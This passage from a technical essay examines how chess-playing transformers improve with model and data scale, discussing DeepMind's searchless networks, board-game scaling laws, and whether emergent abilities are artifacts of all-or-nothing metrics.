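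The improvement from 10,000 to 1 million games mixes the benefit of new positions with the benefit of repeating old ones less. The grid can't separate the two effects because every run uses 5.12 billion training examples, so ten times as many games means a tenth as many passes through the data. Fixing the number of passes would not fully solve the problem. Three passes through the smallest dataset take about 51,000 steps, roughly 1% of the training that the networks in the grid received, so a network stopped there might be undertrained. Separating the effects would require trying several training lengths on each dataset and comparing the best result from each.

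The network size that counts as "sufficient scale" depends on how much data the network has. With only 10,000 games, none of the six sizes came near strong play, and adding parameters beyond a few million made the results worse. Ye and colleagues saw a milder version of this with an imitation network trained on 10,000 games, which did not improve when they added layers. They suggest that a deeper network may not be needed for so little data. The phrase "dataset and model scale" in the DeepMind group's conclusion is therefore more accurate than a claim about size alone.

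### A threshold in depth that appears in only one version

Depth might produce a real threshold. Each layer works on the results of the one before, so a network with few layers can carry out only a few steps in sequence. If a network needed one layer for each move in a line, such as the refutation of rook to e7, a network with too few layers would miss the line however wide it was. The first version of the DeepMind paper suggests that deeper transformers might be able to carry out more steps of a search-like computation.

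The group tested it by changing the number of layers and adjusting the width and related dimensions to keep the number of parameters at about 9 million. The two versions of the paper report these puzzle accuracies:

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 62.3% | 76.2% | 81.3% | 80.4% | not reported |
| Final version | 54.7% | 40.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

In the final version, accuracy nearly doubles between 4 and 8 layers and then stays level. In the first version, a model with two layers already solves most of the puzzles, and each doubling of the layers adds less than the last until accuracy levels off at about 8. Someone who saw only the final version might well conclude that chess skill of this kind needs more than four layers.

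Finer measures in the first version support the view that capabilities improve gradually. As the number of layers increases from 2, action accuracy goes from 54.4% to 59.9%, 62.3% and 62.3%, and Kendall's tau goes from 0.219 to 0.242, 0.254 and 0.255.

The two versions' results differ most for the 4-layer network, by almost 36 percentage points. The first version's runs used 1 million games, labels from half a second of Stockfish's time, 32 value bins and 1,000 test puzzles. With that many puzzles, random selection can shift a score by two or three points either way. The final version extends the series to 32 layers. Its puzzle scores for the main networks also differ from the first version's, but only by a point or two for the largest. A scoring change that small could not explain the 4-layer network's drop from 76% to 41%.

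A failed or badly tuned training run is a more likely explanation for the four-layer result than a minimum depth. If four layers were too few for the necessary computation, two layers should do no better, but in the final version the two-layer network scores 14 points higher. Because the number of parameters was fixed, each depth also had a different width, and a learning rate that works at one width may work badly at another. Repeating the four-layer run a few times would probably settle the question. Without those repeats, the final version's results are weak evidence for a threshold, and the first version's results are evidence against one at these depths.

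### How the claim changed between versions

The group posted the first version on 7 February 2024 and the revision, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), on 21 October. The new title drops the words "grandmaster-level" and "without search". The new abstract drops the sentence saying that strong play arises only at sufficient scale. It instead stresses that memorisation is futile in chess even for large networks, and that a perfect imitation of Stockfish is "still beyond reach".

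The conclusion kept a similar sentence about sufficient scale, so the group evidently did not abandon the claim, but it became more cautious about where the trend leads. The first version said that all the scaling experiments pointed towards eventually closing the gap to Stockfish with a large enough network and enough data, although the results did not make this certain. The final version says it is "unclear" whether more scale would close the gap.

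The later wording fits the evidence better. Ye and colleagues found that Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, solves 99.1% of the puzzle set. The largest DeepMind network fails about five times as many puzzles as Stockfish. Performance across the three networks was still improving with size at 270 million parameters, but three results are too few to tell whether it would keep improving or level off below Stockfish.

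### Which claims the results support

The main runs support the claim that larger networks do better on ratings, puzzles and loss. The grid supports it too, except for the networks that overfitted on 10,000 games. Because of that exception, the claim should include the condition that the data is adequate.

Judging by the main networks, reaching 90% puzzle accuracy takes somewhere between 9 and 136 million parameters. That range is wide, and it changes with the level chosen. On a straight line between the first two ratings, a player rated 2100 would need roughly 20 million parameters and a player rated 2200 roughly 70 million. Ruoss and colleagues never specified what level counts as "strong", so their sentence is true for many possible levels but doesn't identify the scale needed for any of them.

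The main networks can't show a sharp rise in puzzle accuracy with size, because the smallest already solves 88.9% of the puzzles. Accuracy does rise a lot with more data, from perhaps 6–13% with 10,000 games to about 83% with 1 million, but that is a hundredfold increase in data. Each dataset is ten times the size of the one before, so even if most of the rise fell between two neighbouring datasets, the results couldn't show whether it took twice as much data or nine times as much.

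The only closely related measurements at smaller intervals show no jump. Ye and colleagues trained imitation networks on between 5,000 and 100,000 games and found that each doubling of the data raised action accuracy by about the same amount. Between 10,000 and 100,000 games, accuracy rose from 22.1% to 36.6%, a little over four percentage points per doubling. These measurements cover only one prediction target and the lower part of the range, so they don't show what happens between 100,000 games and a million.

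The loss curves from the grid come closest to testing for a break, and they contain one clear change of direction. With 10,000 training games, loss on new positions improves with size up to 2 million parameters, then worsens at 7 million and above because the networks overfit. This may well be a break in a formal sense, but loss gets worse, and the effect disappears with more data, so it doesn't support the idea that networks suddenly become able to play once they are large enough.

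In the range where the networks play well, the ratings, puzzle failures and loss are all consistent with smooth improvement, but they don't prove it. A scaling formula with one break has six adjustable constants, and with only three networks to fit, the break could fall almost anywhere.

### Repeated runs and missing sizes

The published results don't include repeated training runs from different random starting values. The margins of error on the tournament ratings reflect only chance variation in game results, so they would be just as narrow if the 136-million-parameter network had happened to train unusually well. In that case, part of the difference between 198 and 134 points per tenfold increase in parameters would be due to chance in training.

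In the table of variants in the paper's first version, three rows appear to describe the same default network, with 8 layers, 32 bins and labels from half a second of Stockfish's time, but their puzzle accuracies are 81.3%, 83.0% and 83.3%. Either chance in training or a setting that the paper doesn't mention must move the score by about two points. The fall of 0.9 points from 8 to 16 layers in the same table is therefore too small to interpret, and the same caution applies to small differences between neighbouring sizes in the grid.

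Ruoss and colleagues also compared the curves by eye. They did not test whether a smooth formula or one with a break fit the same losses better, although the six model sizes trained on 1 million games would have allowed at least a rough test.

The most serious gap is that no single grid covers the whole range. The 9-million-parameter network solved about 83% of the puzzles when trained with the grid's recipe and 88.9% with the main one. The main recipe used ten times as many games, at least eight times as many training examples, four times as many bins and a lower learning rate. A chart that joined the two experiments by parameter count would therefore show a jump at 9 million parameters caused by the change in recipe rather than by size. Cost probably explains the lack of a single grid, since each main network used 128 of Google's machine-learning chips and each variant used only four.

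The largest measured gain in rating occurs between 9 and 136 million parameters, but no network between those sizes was trained with the main recipe. The grid includes a 34-million-parameter design that could be used to test this range. If strength grows steadily with the logarithm of size, that design should reach a rating of about 2140 when trained on all 10 million games. A rating near 2050 would instead mean that most of the gain comes above 34 million parameters.

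## How the measure of strength changes the shape of the curve

Changing how strength is measured can make steady improvement look sudden, even when the networks stay the same. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many reported jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the answers. Chess is a good place to check this argument because the same networks have puzzle scores, win rates and several kinds of rating.

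### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

The argument starts with a single token, roughly one digit in arithmetic. As a network gets larger, its loss on each token falls smoothly, so the chance p of getting the token right, which is e^(−loss), rises smoothly.

Suppose an answer has L tokens, one per digit, and earns a point only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of a point is p^L. With p = 0.5, a one-digit answer is right half the time and a five-digit answer 3% of the time. With p = 0.9, the figures are 90% and 59%. The five-digit score therefore stays close to zero until p is fairly high, and then climbs fast. The expected number of wrong digits is L(1 − p), which falls in proportion to the chance of a wrong digit. Since both measures are applied to the same answers, the jump comes from the all-or-nothing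 scoring.

If the loss follows a power law, p^L becomes the formula from the Stanford lecture slides, exp(−L · (c/N)^α) for a network with N parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues don't need that exact form, and they admit that errors are not independent. Their argument does require that p itself has no jump. If p had one, it would also appear in the count of wrong digits.

Their formula supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it, though. Solving p^L = q gives the size at which accuracy reaches a level q:

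N = c · (L / ln(1/q))^(1/α).

Raising the score from 10% to 90% requires multiplying N by 21.9^(1/α), whatever the value of L. A longer answer only shifts the whole climb to larger N, by a factor of L^(1/α). With only a few sizes, a late climb can easily be mistaken for a sharp one, because long answers score near zero at sizes where short answers already do well. But the climb is sharp in the strict sense only if α is large, and α describes how fast the loss falls, not how answers are scored.

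Multiple-choice questions are different because their scoring rule contains a step. If only the network's top choice counts, giving the right one of two options a probability of 49% is scored as a failure, and 51% as a success. The average over a whole test can still rise gradually, since different questions change from wrong to right at different network sizes. It jumps only if many of them change at about the same size.

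### The 2023 evidence from language and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 at four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on adding four-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump as the models grew. The group then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, and found that the models improved smoothly. When they added more test problems, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

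"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-bench, where at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. Exact string match accepts only a perfect answer, and multiple-choice grade looks only at the top option. For LaMDA, a family of Google language models, the jumps disappeared when multiple-choice grade was replaced with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities that a model gives to the options.

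Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in networks that handle images. One set of networks learned to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild photographs seemed to appear suddenly with size.

The image experiments are the clearest evidence here because they prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they can't show that one created the jumps in language models. The GPT-3 tests are more direct evidence of that, but they cover only four model sizes, and the last step is a 26-fold increase in parameters. A real break inside that gap would be hard to tell from steady growth. The 92% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems if most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics anyway. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*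 notes that the change of metric removed the jump for only three LaMDA tasks, and it rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate". Its objection to the results from extra test problems has merit, because Schaeffer and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic accuracy axis, where going from 0.1% to 1% looks as big as going from 10% to 100%. On a linear axis, accuracy still climbs late.

### Puzzles in which every move must be right

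Puzzle accuracy has the same all-or-nothing form as exact string match. If a network finds each move with the same chance, and its errors are independent, the formula p^L gives these results:

| Accuracy per move | One-move puzzle | Three moves | Five moves | Ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

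An improvement from 70% to 90% per move adds 20 percentage points on one-move puzzles and 42 on five-move puzzles.

Real puzzles follow the formula only in part. Miłosz and colleagues tested their starting network, a strong searchless model from the Leela Chess Zero project, on both single moves and whole puzzles. In a set of 100,000 puzzles, with about 2.3 moves to find in each, it chose the wrong move in 6,840 of 231,739 positions, an accuracy of 97.05% per move. The formula predicts that the network would solve 93.3% of the puzzles, and it solved 93.85%. The match is close, but the formula's prediction could not be far off for a network that makes so few mistakes.

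The 270-million-parameter imitation model in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* is a better test because it is weaker. It agreed with Stockfish's first choice in 70.5% of puzzle positions and solved 58.8% of the puzzles. The solutions average 3.69 moves, which probably counts both sides and leaves about 2.3 for the model to find. If its errors were independent, it would then solve only about 45% of the puzzles, so the errors must cluster, with some puzzles easy throughout and others hard at several points. Clustering weakens the metric effect. If a network always found either all the moves of a puzzle or none of them, puzzle accuracy would equal accuracy per move, and solution length wouldn't matter.

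Long solutions are also harder regardless of scoring, because finding the first move requires seeing further ahead. The same Leela network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% of mates in three, 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the network solves that position as often as any other mate in four, it finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2), compared with 99% for a mate in two. First-move errors then account for about 25 of the 42 percentage points that the network loses on mates in five, and errors on later moves account for the rest.

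The mix of puzzles in a test can hide a jump as well as create one. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) recommends looking at easy and hard questions separately before claiming that an ability emerged. The DeepMind puzzles range from very easy to very hard, so their average combines very different tasks. If hard puzzles make up 5% of a test and a network's accuracy on them jumps from 10% to 90%, that raises the overall score by four points, which looks like ordinary progress. Miłosz and colleagues' starting network scored 93.9% on the full set but 60.0% on puzzles rated 2400 or more.

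### Winning a game and winning a match

A win rate looks like a natural place to find a jump, because it follows an S-shaped curve. Against a fixed opponent, the expected score is 10% when a player is 382 rating points weaker and 90% when the player is 382 points stronger. The climb therefore takes

2 × 400 × log₁₀ 9 ≈ 763 points.

Between the two smaller sizes, DeepMind's networks gained about 198 points per tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a gain of 763 points would take 3.9 tenfold increases, or about 7,000 times as many parameters. DeepMind's main networks span only a factor of 30, so a plot of their win rates would show only part of the S-shaped curve and look almost straight.

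By the same arithmetic, the rating must grow by at least 800 points per tenfold increase in scale for the win rate to climb from 10% to 90% within a ninefold increase. The measured growth is a quarter of that, or 200 points per tenfold increase.

The curve is much steeper if strength is measured by who wins a match. In a match of 100 games, luck largely averages out, so a small advantage in each game makes a player very likely to win. Leaving draws aside, the chance of scoring more than half rises from 10% to 90% as the expected score per game goes from about 44% to 57%. That is a gain of about 89 rating points, which requires less than three times as many parameters at the rate DeepMind's networks improved with size. The same networks, growing steadily in rating, would therefore show no jump in single games and a sharp rise in long matches. Both results would be correct, but the sharp rise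 would reflect the length of the match more than how chess skill develops.

### Success rates too small to see

As with the invented endgames, a test that is too short can hide the progress of weak networks. If a network solves 0.05% of all puzzles of some kind, the chance that it solves none in a test of 1,000 is

(1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 61%.

A model that solves none of 1,000 puzzles could still plausibly have a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. At a true rate of 0.05%, a test needs some 6,000 puzzles to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. Schaeffer and colleagues give three causes of apparent emergence: the choice of metric, test sets too small to measure such low rates, and too few large models.

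Large tests also matter near the top of the scale. With 10,000 puzzles, Miłosz and colleagues had a margin of error of 0.45 percentage points, larger than many of the differences they wanted to measure. They built the set of 100,000 puzzles to reduce the margin to 0.15 points.

When new test puzzles are scarce, repeated sampling can help. The network attempts each puzzle many times, drawing moves at random according to the probabilities it gives them instead of always playing the most probable one. With 100 attempts at each of 1,000 puzzles, a success rate of 0.05% would yield about 50 successes. Repeated attempts reveal small chances of success on the puzzles in the test, but they don't make the test more representative, and all 50 successes could come from a single puzzle.

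Results from a network that samples its moves are not comparable with results from one that always plays its top move, so a fair curve has to use the same method at every size. In one endgame that Miłosz and colleagues analysed, only one of 24 moves gives checkmate. Their starting network gave that move a probability of 68.7%, so the network always finds the mate when it plays its top move but misses it almost a third of the time when it samples.

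If a chess network outputs a probability for every move, multiplying the probabilities of the correct moves gives the exact chance that it plays the whole solution, without any sampling. Miłosz and colleagues call this the solution probability. It is continuous and above zero even for a very weak network, so it could show progress long before the first puzzle counts as solved. For mates in five, their starting network had a typical solution probability of 16%, although it solved 58% of them when it played its top moves.

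### "Grandmaster level" and the choice of opponents

According to Zhao, apparent jumps can come from applying a threshold to a smooth score. "Grandmaster level" is such a threshold. It divides players at one rating, even though those just above and below it are almost equally strong.

The label also depends on whose opponents set the rating. DeepMind's largest network reached 2895 on Lichess against humans and 2299 against bots. If both numbers belonged to the same scale, the network would be expected to score 97% against itself. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, the DeepMind group offers three possible explanations:

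- Humans tend to resign when they are clearly losing, while bots play on. This gives a network that dawdles in won positions more chances to spoil them.
- Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups of ratings may not line up.
- A chess National Master who looked at the network's games thought that it made occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely.

The second explanation concerns only the ratings. The other two would mean that the network really is less effective against bots, and the published results can't distinguish between these explanations. The group's rule for finishing won games with Stockfish's help should have reduced the first problem, but nobody measured by how much. Comparing the gap across network sizes would have helped, but only the largest network played humans.

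This makes it impossible to say at what size grandmaster play begins. If the 596-point gap between humans and bots also applied to the smaller networks' tournament ratings, the 9-million-parameter network would be rated about 2620 against humans, above the 2500 that the grandmaster title requires. But if Lichess ratings are 300 points higher than the international federation's, as critics of the grandmaster label have suggested, its rating would drop to about 2320, and a network would need about 70 million parameters to reach 2500. With a correction of 200 points, it would need about 20 million.

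With only three networks to compare, the choice of opponents can determine whether gains appear to grow or shrink with size. In DeepMind's own tournament, the gain per tenfold increase in parameters fell from 198 points in the first step up in size to 134 in the second. Against bots on Lichess, the networks were rated 2054, 2156 and 2299, a gain per tenfold increase of about 86 points for the first step and 480 for the second. Someone who had only the Lichess ratings might well report that chess strength rises sharply above 136 million parameters. The tournament is better evidence, because all the programs in it played each other a fixed number of times, while the pool of opponents on Lichess changes.

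### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Puzzle accuracy and playing strength rose together in DeepMind's main networks, but not in the network that Miłosz and colleagues trained further on puzzles. Only 2,000 steps of this extra training raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.85% to 96.80% but lowered its playing strength by 258 Elo points. On puzzles rated 2400 or more, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 68.0%. The group had removed the test puzzles from the training data beforehand. In 1,000 games against the version without the extra training, the network won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

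The group attributes this to puzzles being an unusual sample of chess positions. Each puzzle has a winning idea, and usually only one move works. Most positions in a game have no such idea, so training only on puzzles gave the network no practice in handling them, and it lost skills that puzzles don't test.

In another failed experiment, they trained copies of the network through self-play, with a bonus for spreading probability over many moves. A version with a very large bonus still solved 83% of 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original network. Someone who knew only its puzzle score would probably think it was a decent player.

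Networks with different training can also have nearly the same puzzle score but very different strength. In the DeepMind tournament, the 9-million-parameter transformer and the policy network of Leela Chess Zero solved 88.9% and 88.6% of the puzzles, but Leela's network had a rating 267 points higher. Three programs with puzzle accuracy around 95.5% had ratings from 2299 to 2470. Ruoss and colleagues warn that such comparisons mix many differences, including the fact that Leela and AlphaZero receive the earlier moves of the game. These differences make puzzle accuracy a risky stand-in for strength. It tracks strength when only the network's size changes, but when other things change too, puzzle accuracy may jump while strength stays the same or even falls.

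### Replies to the metric argument

Schaeffer said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The underlying paper is much more careful. It says that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in it should be taken to mean that language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine found other scientists who thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

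One objection is that some tasks are worth nothing until they are completely solved. Windows on Theory compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply. Similarly, a chess player who gives up a queen to force mate in four usually loses if they find the first three moves but miss the last. When people care only about complete success, an all-or-nothing score is the right measure, and the sudden rise in usefulness is real even though the underlying skill grew steadily.

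Much of the argument survives this objection. Havlík reads it as the claim that people are mistaken to call an ability emergent because it was unpredictable if a smooth measure would have made it predictable. On this reading, harsh metrics are still acceptable, and smooth ones aren't ranked above them. The argument then depends entirely on prediction, where the second objection is more serious.

To predict when a network will start to solve a hard task, one has to know beforehand which smaller skills the task combines and how success depends on them. Windows on Theory points out that for many real tasks nobody knows this until a model has solved them. A smooth measure found only after that is too late to serve as a forecast. Even someone who could predict a network's loss exactly might not know which tasks it would solve that a network trained with a tenth of the computation could not.

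Long tasks also magnify small errors in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects 85% accuracy per move and the true figure turns out to be 90%. The forecaster would then predict a solve rate of 44% instead of 59% on five-move puzzles, and 20% instead of 35% on ten-move puzzles. A per-move forecast that was off by only five points produces puzzle forecasts that are off by about 15.

The choice of measure can make progress look smooth by chance as well as abrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 families of models, so a few of the combinations (some 88,000, although they put it at about a million) will seem to jump by chance. Someone who searches through 40 metrics for a smooth curve could find one the same way. Continuous measures can also disagree with each other, even when they are calculated from the same probabilities.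 When Miłosz and colleagues trained a network by self-play with nothing to keep it from concentrating on a few moves, its average solution probability on the hardest puzzles doubled, from 30% to 60%. The geometric mean, which falls heavily when even a few solutions get a probability near zero, dropped from 20% to 1%.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) report that some jumps also appear on continuous measures. The scoring rule can't explain those jumps.

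Progress in chess is unusually easy to forecast. A puzzle divides into moves, a match divides into games, and the Elo formula connects ratings to results, so anyone can write down the measure and the prediction before training the next network. It is harder to forecast when a language model will be able to carry out a long research project, because there is no agreed list of steps for one.

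## How strength grows in other game-playing networks, and what moves the required scale

DeepMind's three main chess networks are too few to show whether strength usually grows smoothly with scale. Researchers can test this more thoroughly on simpler board games, where they can train hundreds of small networks and compare the best ones with perfect play.

### Hex on boards of seven sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same at every board size, so a researcher can make the game harder just by enlarging the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved copies of the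 networks at intervals during training and played them against each other. The copies were rated on a scale where zero is perfect play, which an existing Hex program achieves on these boards.

For each amount of training computation, Jones took the highest rating that any network had reached. On every board, the resulting curve is flat at the level of random play, climbs, and is flat again at perfect play. During the climb it follows

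rating = 510 · log₁₀(computation) − 430 · width − 4400,

where width is the number of cells along one side. Strength therefore grows by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation, whatever the board. Each step up in board size multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

Jones had wondered whether strength would show spikes, for instance from a network learning a key insight, and found none. But the curve does bend where play becomes better than random. Below that point, more computation doesn't raise the rating, so the start of the climb can't be anticipated from the rating alone. The bend may well count as a break, although the fitted formula exaggerates it by making it sharp instead of rounded. Jones could also forecast it, using a formula fitted to the smaller boards to predict the curves on the larger ones. The error shrank as more small boards were added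 to the fit.

The climb from random to perfect play is sharper on smaller boards. By the fitted constants, random play is 240 points below perfect play on the 3×3 board and 1,860 points below it on the 9×9 board. (In Jones's text, this gap grows even faster.) The networks gain 510 points per tenfold increase in computation on both boards, so the whole climb takes a threefold increase on the smallest board and a 4,400-fold increase on the largest. The rise is sharp on the smallest board because there is very little to learn about 3×3 Hex. In a game as deep as chess, the same rate of learning would spread the climb over many tenfold increases.

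Jones kept only the best network at each amount of computation, which favours smooth curves. A jump in one design's strength would not show if another design reached the intermediate levels of strength.

### Why a straight line in Elo is a power law

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) ran a similar experiment with Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating one quarter of the board. The networks had between 4 and 256 neurons per layer, and Neumann and Gros trained each version six times from different random starting values, a check that the DeepMind results lack. In both games, the average rating rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of parameters and levelled off only when the networks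 came close to perfect play.

Elo ratings are themselves logarithms. The system assumes that every player has a strength γ, a positive number, and that player 1 can expect to score

E = γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

against player 2. A player three times as strong as the opponent scores 75%. The rating is R = 400 · log₁₀ γ. If the rating rises by c points per tenfold increase in scale N, then

γ = constant · N^(c/400).

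If Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of scale, strength grows as a power law, the same type of law that describes the loss of language models. The exponent determines a network's expected score against a network half its size.

| Game | Axis | Elo per tenfold | Exponent | Expected score with twice the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | training computation | about 500 | 1.25 | 70% |
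| Connect Four | parameters | 352 | 0.88 | 65% |
| Pentago | parameters | 348 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | training computation | 220 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Chess (DeepMind, 9 to 136 million) | parameters | 198 | 0.50 | 58% |

Neumann and Gros cannot explain why the exponent for computation is so much larger in Hex. They suggest that the cause may be the game itself, or the fact that Jones varied depth and width together while they varied only width. The figures for Connect Four and Pentago are nearly identical, even though a player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. But two games are not enough to establish a common law.

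The slope also depends on how long the networks train. When Neumann and Gros stopped training early, the ratings still followed a straight line, but a flatter one. The networks' loss, measured on positions labelled by a program that solves the game, did not predict how playing strength grew with size. In DeepMind's main chess networks, by contrast, loss and strength improved together.

### How far self-play limits the comparison

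The networks in all three games learned through self-play, while DeepMind's chess networks learned from a fixed set of Stockfish labels. In self-play, a stronger network produces better games to learn from, so data quality rises with network size. The slopes in the table therefore measure somewhat different things, and the Hex figure is not a sound basis for predicting chess ratings.

Jones's networks also searched 64 positions per move, in both training and test games. Search can compensate for gaps in what a network has learned, so it might smooth the curve. On the 9×9 board, Jones found that ten times as much training computation made up for roughly a fifteenfold cut in the computation spent on playing, down to a search of a single position. By that rule, a player that gives up its 64-position search needs about 34 times as much training computation to stay equally strong. Removing search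 therefore raises the required scale, but Jones saw no sign that it makes the growth abrupt.

Self-play could magnify jumps, because a network that discovers a new idea then trains on games that contain it. The absence of jumps in three games is therefore fairly good evidence that strength at a board game can grow smoothly. Jones warns, however, that this might hold only for games with simple rules, like Hex.

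### Chess networks at more than one size

Other searchless chess networks are a closer comparison, although most families have only two or three sizes. Maia-3, by Monroe and colleagues, predicts which move a human player of a given rating will choose. On about 884,000 positions from Lichess games, the network with 5 million parameters predicted 55.4% of the moves, the one with 23 million 56.6%, and the one with 79 million 57.1%. Accuracy therefore rose by 1.8 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters between the first two sizes and by 0.9 between the last two. This slowdown is larger than the margins of error, but it is partly due to the smallest network's simplified design, which lowers its accuracy by about 0.2 points.

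Gains in prediction accuracy should slow, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. No network can get close to 100%, and nobody knows where the ceiling is. Predicting human moves is also a different skill from playing well, since a perfect imitation of an average player would play at an average level.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), an earlier paper from the same line of work, compared the playing strength of networks of two sizes. Choosing moves in a single pass, the network with 6 million parameters was rated 2105 and the one with 243 million was rated 2347, a gain of about 150 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The larger network also had over nine times as many training games, so size alone may account for less than that. Puzzle accuracy rose much more steeply, from 65.3% to 93.5%. In this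 comparison, the smaller network was rated about 100 points higher than DeepMind's 9-million-parameter model, but its puzzle accuracy was 20 percentage points lower. Which recipe needs the smaller network therefore depends on whether the goal is to win games or to solve puzzles.

Independent tests don't always rank DeepMind's own networks in order of size. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) had each network play 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. The 9-million-parameter network was rated 2403, the 136-million one 2584 and the 270-million one 2505. The 79-point rating gap between the two larger networks corresponds to expected scores of 96.6% and 94.8%, a difference of 18 points in 1,000 games. Against an opponent this weak, drawing a few won games can lower a rating by dozens of points. The largest network did better than the middle one against two of Badanin's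 own models and worse against a third. These results support an improvement from 9 million parameters to the larger sizes, but not a clear ranking of the two larger networks.

### Two skills and one bottleneck

Growth can also stall because a task combines several skills that improve with different training data. In *Tracking vs. Deciding*, Li and Jiang (2026) trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it the board. The model must first work out where the pieces are, which they call tracking, and then choose a good move. Weak players' games help with tracking because they lead to a wide variety of positions, while strong players' games help with choosing moves. When Li and Jiang removed the low-rated games, the model got worse.

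They describe overall performance P as limited by the weaker skill:

P ≤ min(T, Q),

where T is the quality of tracking and Q the quality of decisions. They enlarged the model from 28 to 120 million parameters, which improved tracking, and gave games by stronger players more weight in training, which improved decisions. The two changes together gained more than the sum of their separate gains.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the small model has T = 60 and Q = 65, and performance equals the lower of the two. Enlarging the model raises T to 80, but performance rises only to 65 because Q now limits it. The new weighting raises Q to 85, but this doesn't help the small model because its T is still 60. With both changes, performance rises to 80. Enlarging the model therefore adds 5 points with the old weighting and 20 with the new one, so someone who tested only the old weighting would conclude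 that a larger network hardly helps.

This kind of bottleneck can cause a real bend in a growth curve at the size where one skill overtakes the other. Li and Jiang compared only two model sizes, so their results can't show whether that happens in practice. Their final model reached a rating of 2570 in very fast games on Lichess. They also found that weighting strong players' games too heavily damaged tracking even while the validation loss improved, so loss can be a misleading measure in chess too.

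### When more layers stop helping

Ye and colleagues provide the clearest case of a training recipe changing the effect of size. They compared a plain imitation transformer, which predicts Stockfish's best move directly, with a diffusion model, which also predicts the positions and moves that would follow. The diffusion model starts with blanks in place of all these tokens and fills them in over 20 rounds, so a later position in the line can influence the choice of the first move. It produces one line of play and doesn't run a separate search program, although Ye and colleagues call the process implicit search. The table gives the share of positions in which each network chose Stockfish's move.

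| Layers | Plain, 10,000 games | Diffusion, 10,000 games | Plain, 100,000 games | Diffusion, 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | 12.0% | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 26.6% | 35.4% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 23.1% | 36.5% | 36.9% | 42.6% |
| 8 | 22.1% | 41.3% | 36.6% | 48.7% |
| 16 | 21.6% | 42.9% | 35.0% | 51.9% |

The plain network stops improving after 2 layers when trained on 10,000 games and after 4 layers when trained on 100,000. The diffusion model keeps improving up to 16 layers in both cases. The plain network does not reach 40% accuracy at any tested depth, while the diffusion model reaches it with 4 layers and 100,000 games. Someone who tested only the plain network might have concluded that adding more layers does not help with this task.

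With 100,000 games, successive doublings of the diffusion model's layers raise its accuracy by 20, 11, 6 and 3 percentage points, each gain a little over half the previous one. This looks more like smooth growth towards a ceiling than a threshold, even though the first doubling nearly triples the accuracy.

Ye and colleagues also tested where the benefit comes from. With 10,000 games and 8 layers, adding random future moves and random positions to the training data barely raised accuracy, from 22.1% for the plain network to 22.7%. Random moves paired with the positions they actually lead to raised it to 39.5%, and Stockfish's moves raised it only slightly more, to 41.3%. So the model benefits mainly from learning how moves change the board. The training method also matters, because an ordinary transformer that learned to predict the same future line token by token reached only 27.4%.

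After training on 10,000 games, the diffusion model had a tournament rating of 1728, 207 points above the plain action-value network trained on 100,000 games. To reach a rating of 1700 in that tournament, the diffusion model needed less than a tenth as many games as the plain network.

### Chessformer: the same strength for less computation

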